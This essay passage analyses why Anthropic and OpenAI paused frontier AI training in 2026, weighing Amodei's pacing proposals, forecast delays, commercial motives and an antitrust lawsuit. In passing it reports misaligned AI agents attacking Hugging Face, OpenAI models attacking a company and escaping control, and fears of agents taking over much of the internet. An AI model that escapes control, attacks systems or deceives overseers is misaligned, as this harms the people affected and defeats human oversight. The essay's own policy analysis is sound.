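These two pauses are fairly easy to reconcile with the race argument. A company that can't contain its own model has to fix its controls even if it cares only about profit, because the next victim may sue and the model may damage the company itself.

Anthropic's delay in November is harder to explain that way. The company put off pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei wrote that the company first wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. He said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied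 by January.

Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects from the teams that make its models more capable. It stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart; six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

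### What Amodei proposed

The November delay followed months of calls for everyone to slow down. In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) describes the letter and its critics. On 12 September Amodei set out his own plan.

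In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for doing so. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by misaligned AI agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

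He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study. Today's models can do both, and he believed that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

A developer can carry out some parts of the plan alone. It can let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee, and Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did. Other parts would be costly or pointless for one company to do alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) added five principles for a law: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and a way to hold back models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities.

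| Measure | Who has to act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded outside evaluators | Each company can act alone | Anthropic has started, and Amodei wants a law for the others |
| A 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build better ones | Anthropic alone | Anthropic is adopting it as an experiment |
| The same wait for every developer, at 60 to 90 days | Lawmakers | Amodei has proposed it |
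| Shared safety standards and limits on pace | Rivals in democratic countries, with government help | Several company heads support the idea |
| Limits that also bind China | Governments | The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents |

Altman replied to the September essay within hours: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote only "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Hassabis agreed too. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

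A company gives up little by agreeing that everyone should slow down, and Musk's three words didn't commit his to anything specific. On the day of the second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own, proposing shared safety standards and adjustable limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Lotz reports no matching delay by OpenAI that day. In the models of the AGI race, one firm's credible commitment slows its rivals, but it is too early to tell whether Anthropic's has done so.

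### How much time the delays bought

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The figure is so small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the group's forecasters think the estimate is slightly too low.

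The delay may therefore have hurt Anthropic less than Amodei suggested, and even a company in a fierce race can make a small sacrifice. But the two claims are about different delays, since a product can reach customers six weeks late even if AI capable of great harm arrives only three days later. Anthropic also meant to use the time to make the next model harder to steal, which would make it safer whenever it arrived.

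The 14-day waiting period might do more if Anthropic kept to it as AI took over more of the research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the waiting period's effect on when superintelligence would arrive. It uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so the two sets of estimates in the table are not independent.

| | 14-day wait | 60-day wait, or 60 to 90 days for Lifland |
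|---|---|---|
| Delay until AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months |
| Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days |

A waiting period causes a total delay longer than its stated length because it applies again to each new model. It still slows research only modestly, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even the 60-day version adds a delay of about four months, while Amodei had hoped for a year or two.

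Some critics consider that conclusive. Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and accused Amodei of wanting to slow from 90 km/h to 50 when he should stop the car. After the second essay, he raised the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Lifland sees some value in practising the technique, but thinks many years of slower development are needed to make the risk very small. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the two countries would have to agree to slow down.

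Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The disagreement is mostly about how hard alignment is. A modest slowdown would help a great deal if another year of careful work would nearly solve alignment, but a delay of 14 or 90 days would make little difference if the work will take decades.

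### Why the companies held back

Amodei's own explanation is conviction, and Anthropic's actions give it some support. Moving 100 skilled people away from work on more capable models is a bigger sacrifice than writing an essay. But a company with that conviction won't necessarily stop by itself. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post supposed that AI had an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic developed it quickly, but only 60 per cent if somebody else did. A frightened company would then keep developing AI and ask everyone to slow down, which is roughly what Anthropic has done. However, a rival can make the same calculation about itself, and if each company trusts only itself, neither will stop.

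The companies also had reason to fear the government. According to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026), in June the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. The twenty-day ban was longer than OpenAI's September pause, so a company that expected another order might well prefer to pause voluntarily first. This explanation fits OpenAI, whose models had just attacked another company and then escaped again.

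This explanation fits Anthropic less well, because its CEO, Dario Amodei, is asking for more regulation. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as saying that companies should remain liable for harm even if they comply with AI laws, and that states should be free to go further than Congress in most areas. Still, a company that expects strict laws anyway may prefer to help write them.

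Another possibility is that Anthropic wanted to look responsible to investors. It listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest listing on record. The September essay appeared while the company was preparing the listing, and Karpf (2026) remarks in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was very concerned about AI but not enough to delay the sale. But the November announcement came eleven days after the listing, too late to help sell those shares.

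The delay could still have supported Anthropic's share price. The shares had fallen below their $83 issue price the week before the announcement, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. On the day of the announcement, they rose 15.9 per cent to close at $106.45. If shareholders had thought the delay would make Anthropic lose its place in the race, we would expect them to have sold. But one day's price is weak evidence, since shares move for many reasons.

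A comfortable lead would also explain much of this restraint. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it called for slowing it down. OpenAI's two pauses had lasted 25 days in total, though the first covered only part of its training. Karpf also suspected that Chinese developers were falling behind as American companies made their models harder to copy. In the race models, a leader takes more care when it is well ahead, and Anthropic promises in its own policy to delay when it has a clear lead.

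We can't tell these motives apart by timing alone, but they don't all explain the same events. Damage to the company and fear of the government are enough to explain OpenAI's pauses. Anthropic seems to have held back only because it believed it should and had enough of a lead to risk waiting. If so, we should expect Anthropic to show less restraint when a rival catches up.

The delay might also have been less real than it sounded. Another commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Someone replied that a whistleblower would probably expose such a public deception. Embedded evaluators could settle such questions more reliably. METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine its data and interview staff, reported in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year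 earlier, a finding that a company calling for a slowdown would be unlikely to publicise itself.

Karpf objects that the evaluators can't punish anyone. Amodei likens them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks listen because the state can penalise them. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, had a related complaint about the summer's slowdowns. He told Fortune (2026) that they were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and said that companies still seemed to lack serious controls to prevent harm.

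### Whether a slowdown would serve the leaders

A harsher charge is that the leading companies talk about danger to protect their position. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that the word "frontier" in Amodei's essay "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". The July letter met the same suspicion. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, had already dismissed an earlier Anthropic proposal for a global brake, telling Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*).

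A company that delays only itself does not gain protection from competitors. Suppose Anthropic is 13 weeks ahead of its nearest rival. If it alone waits six weeks, its lead shrinks to seven weeks, but if every company waits six weeks, it keeps its full lead and has more time to sell its existing products. The charge of seeking protection from competitors therefore applies much more to the proposals for the whole industry than to the delay Anthropic imposed on itself.

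Rules can also favour large companies. If hosting evaluators and passing audits cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.2 per cent of revenue for a developer earning $10 billion and 20 per cent for one earning $100 million. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by applying the rules only to the most capable models, but a cheaper competitor would then face the full cost just as it caught up with the leaders.

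Altman and Musk's support is some evidence against a plot by Anthropic, since rivals have little reason to help a leader stay ahead. But all of them might gain if it were harder for newcomers to enter the market. The dissent of Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, is also inconclusive, because Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and profits when they hurry.

A proposal can be right even if it serves the companies that make it. The law that the large Staffordshire potteries wanted might have hurt their smaller competitors, but it would also have shortened the children's working hours. Still, the companies' self-interest is a good reason for someone else to write the rules. Karpf accepts Amodei's premise that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and for that reason thinks the industry can't be trusted to regulate itself.

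Amodei argues that competition can also raise standards, which he calls a race to the top. His best example is hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Workers' scruples also raise standards in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, where an ethical firm can hire more cheaply.

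The evidence comes from Amodei himself, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. He also thinks the company's strategy intensifies the race it is meant to restrain. Anthropic tries to lead so that other companies will copy its safety practices, but its lead also pushes them to build more capable models. The harm would outweigh the benefit if, as he believes, even the best safety practices are far from good enough. Amodei admits the tension and says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

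### The law against agreeing to slow down

Competition law, which stood in the way of the Dutch supermarkets' plan for chicken, may also forbid AI companies from agreeing to improve their products more slowly.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They hope to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed, mostly through the public statements of 12 September, to slow down, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. There was no public report of a ruling by early December.

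The subscribers object to private companies agreeing on the pace among themselves, which they call a "shortcut", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, argued that an agreement between companies would be dangerous as well as illegal, because safety would then depend on self-serving deals between powerful businesses.

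American courts usually require evidence of an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour by rivals. Four executives who publicly praise the same essay may share an opinion, but companies can also use public statements to let rivals know what they will do. The subscribers also cite the July letter, whose signatories wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". This is a fair summary of the race argument, and the subscribers are using it as evidence that the companies wanted a way out of competing.

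If the court did find an agreement, a good motive might not make it legal. An American engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), on the ground that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The AI companies could reply that they are discussing safety, not prices, but a limit on how fast products improve would restrict one of the main things they compete on.

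Amodei wrote in September that the government should mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. Much of it can proceed without one, since a company can test its own models or publish a new safeguard without consulting anyone. A joint limit on the pace of development most needs the protection of a waiver, but it could also most easily benefit the companies at their customers' expense.

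Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could specify which discussions between companies they consider harmless, such as warning one another about a newly found danger. Guidance would protect companies less than an exemption, because private customers can sue even when the government chooses not to, as these subscribers did.

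A law that set the same limit for every developer would avoid the problem, since companies could obey it without making an agreement with each other. Until Congress passes one, the safest course under antitrust law is for each company to decide alone, as Anthropic did in November, and accept the disadvantage of waiting while its rivals continue.
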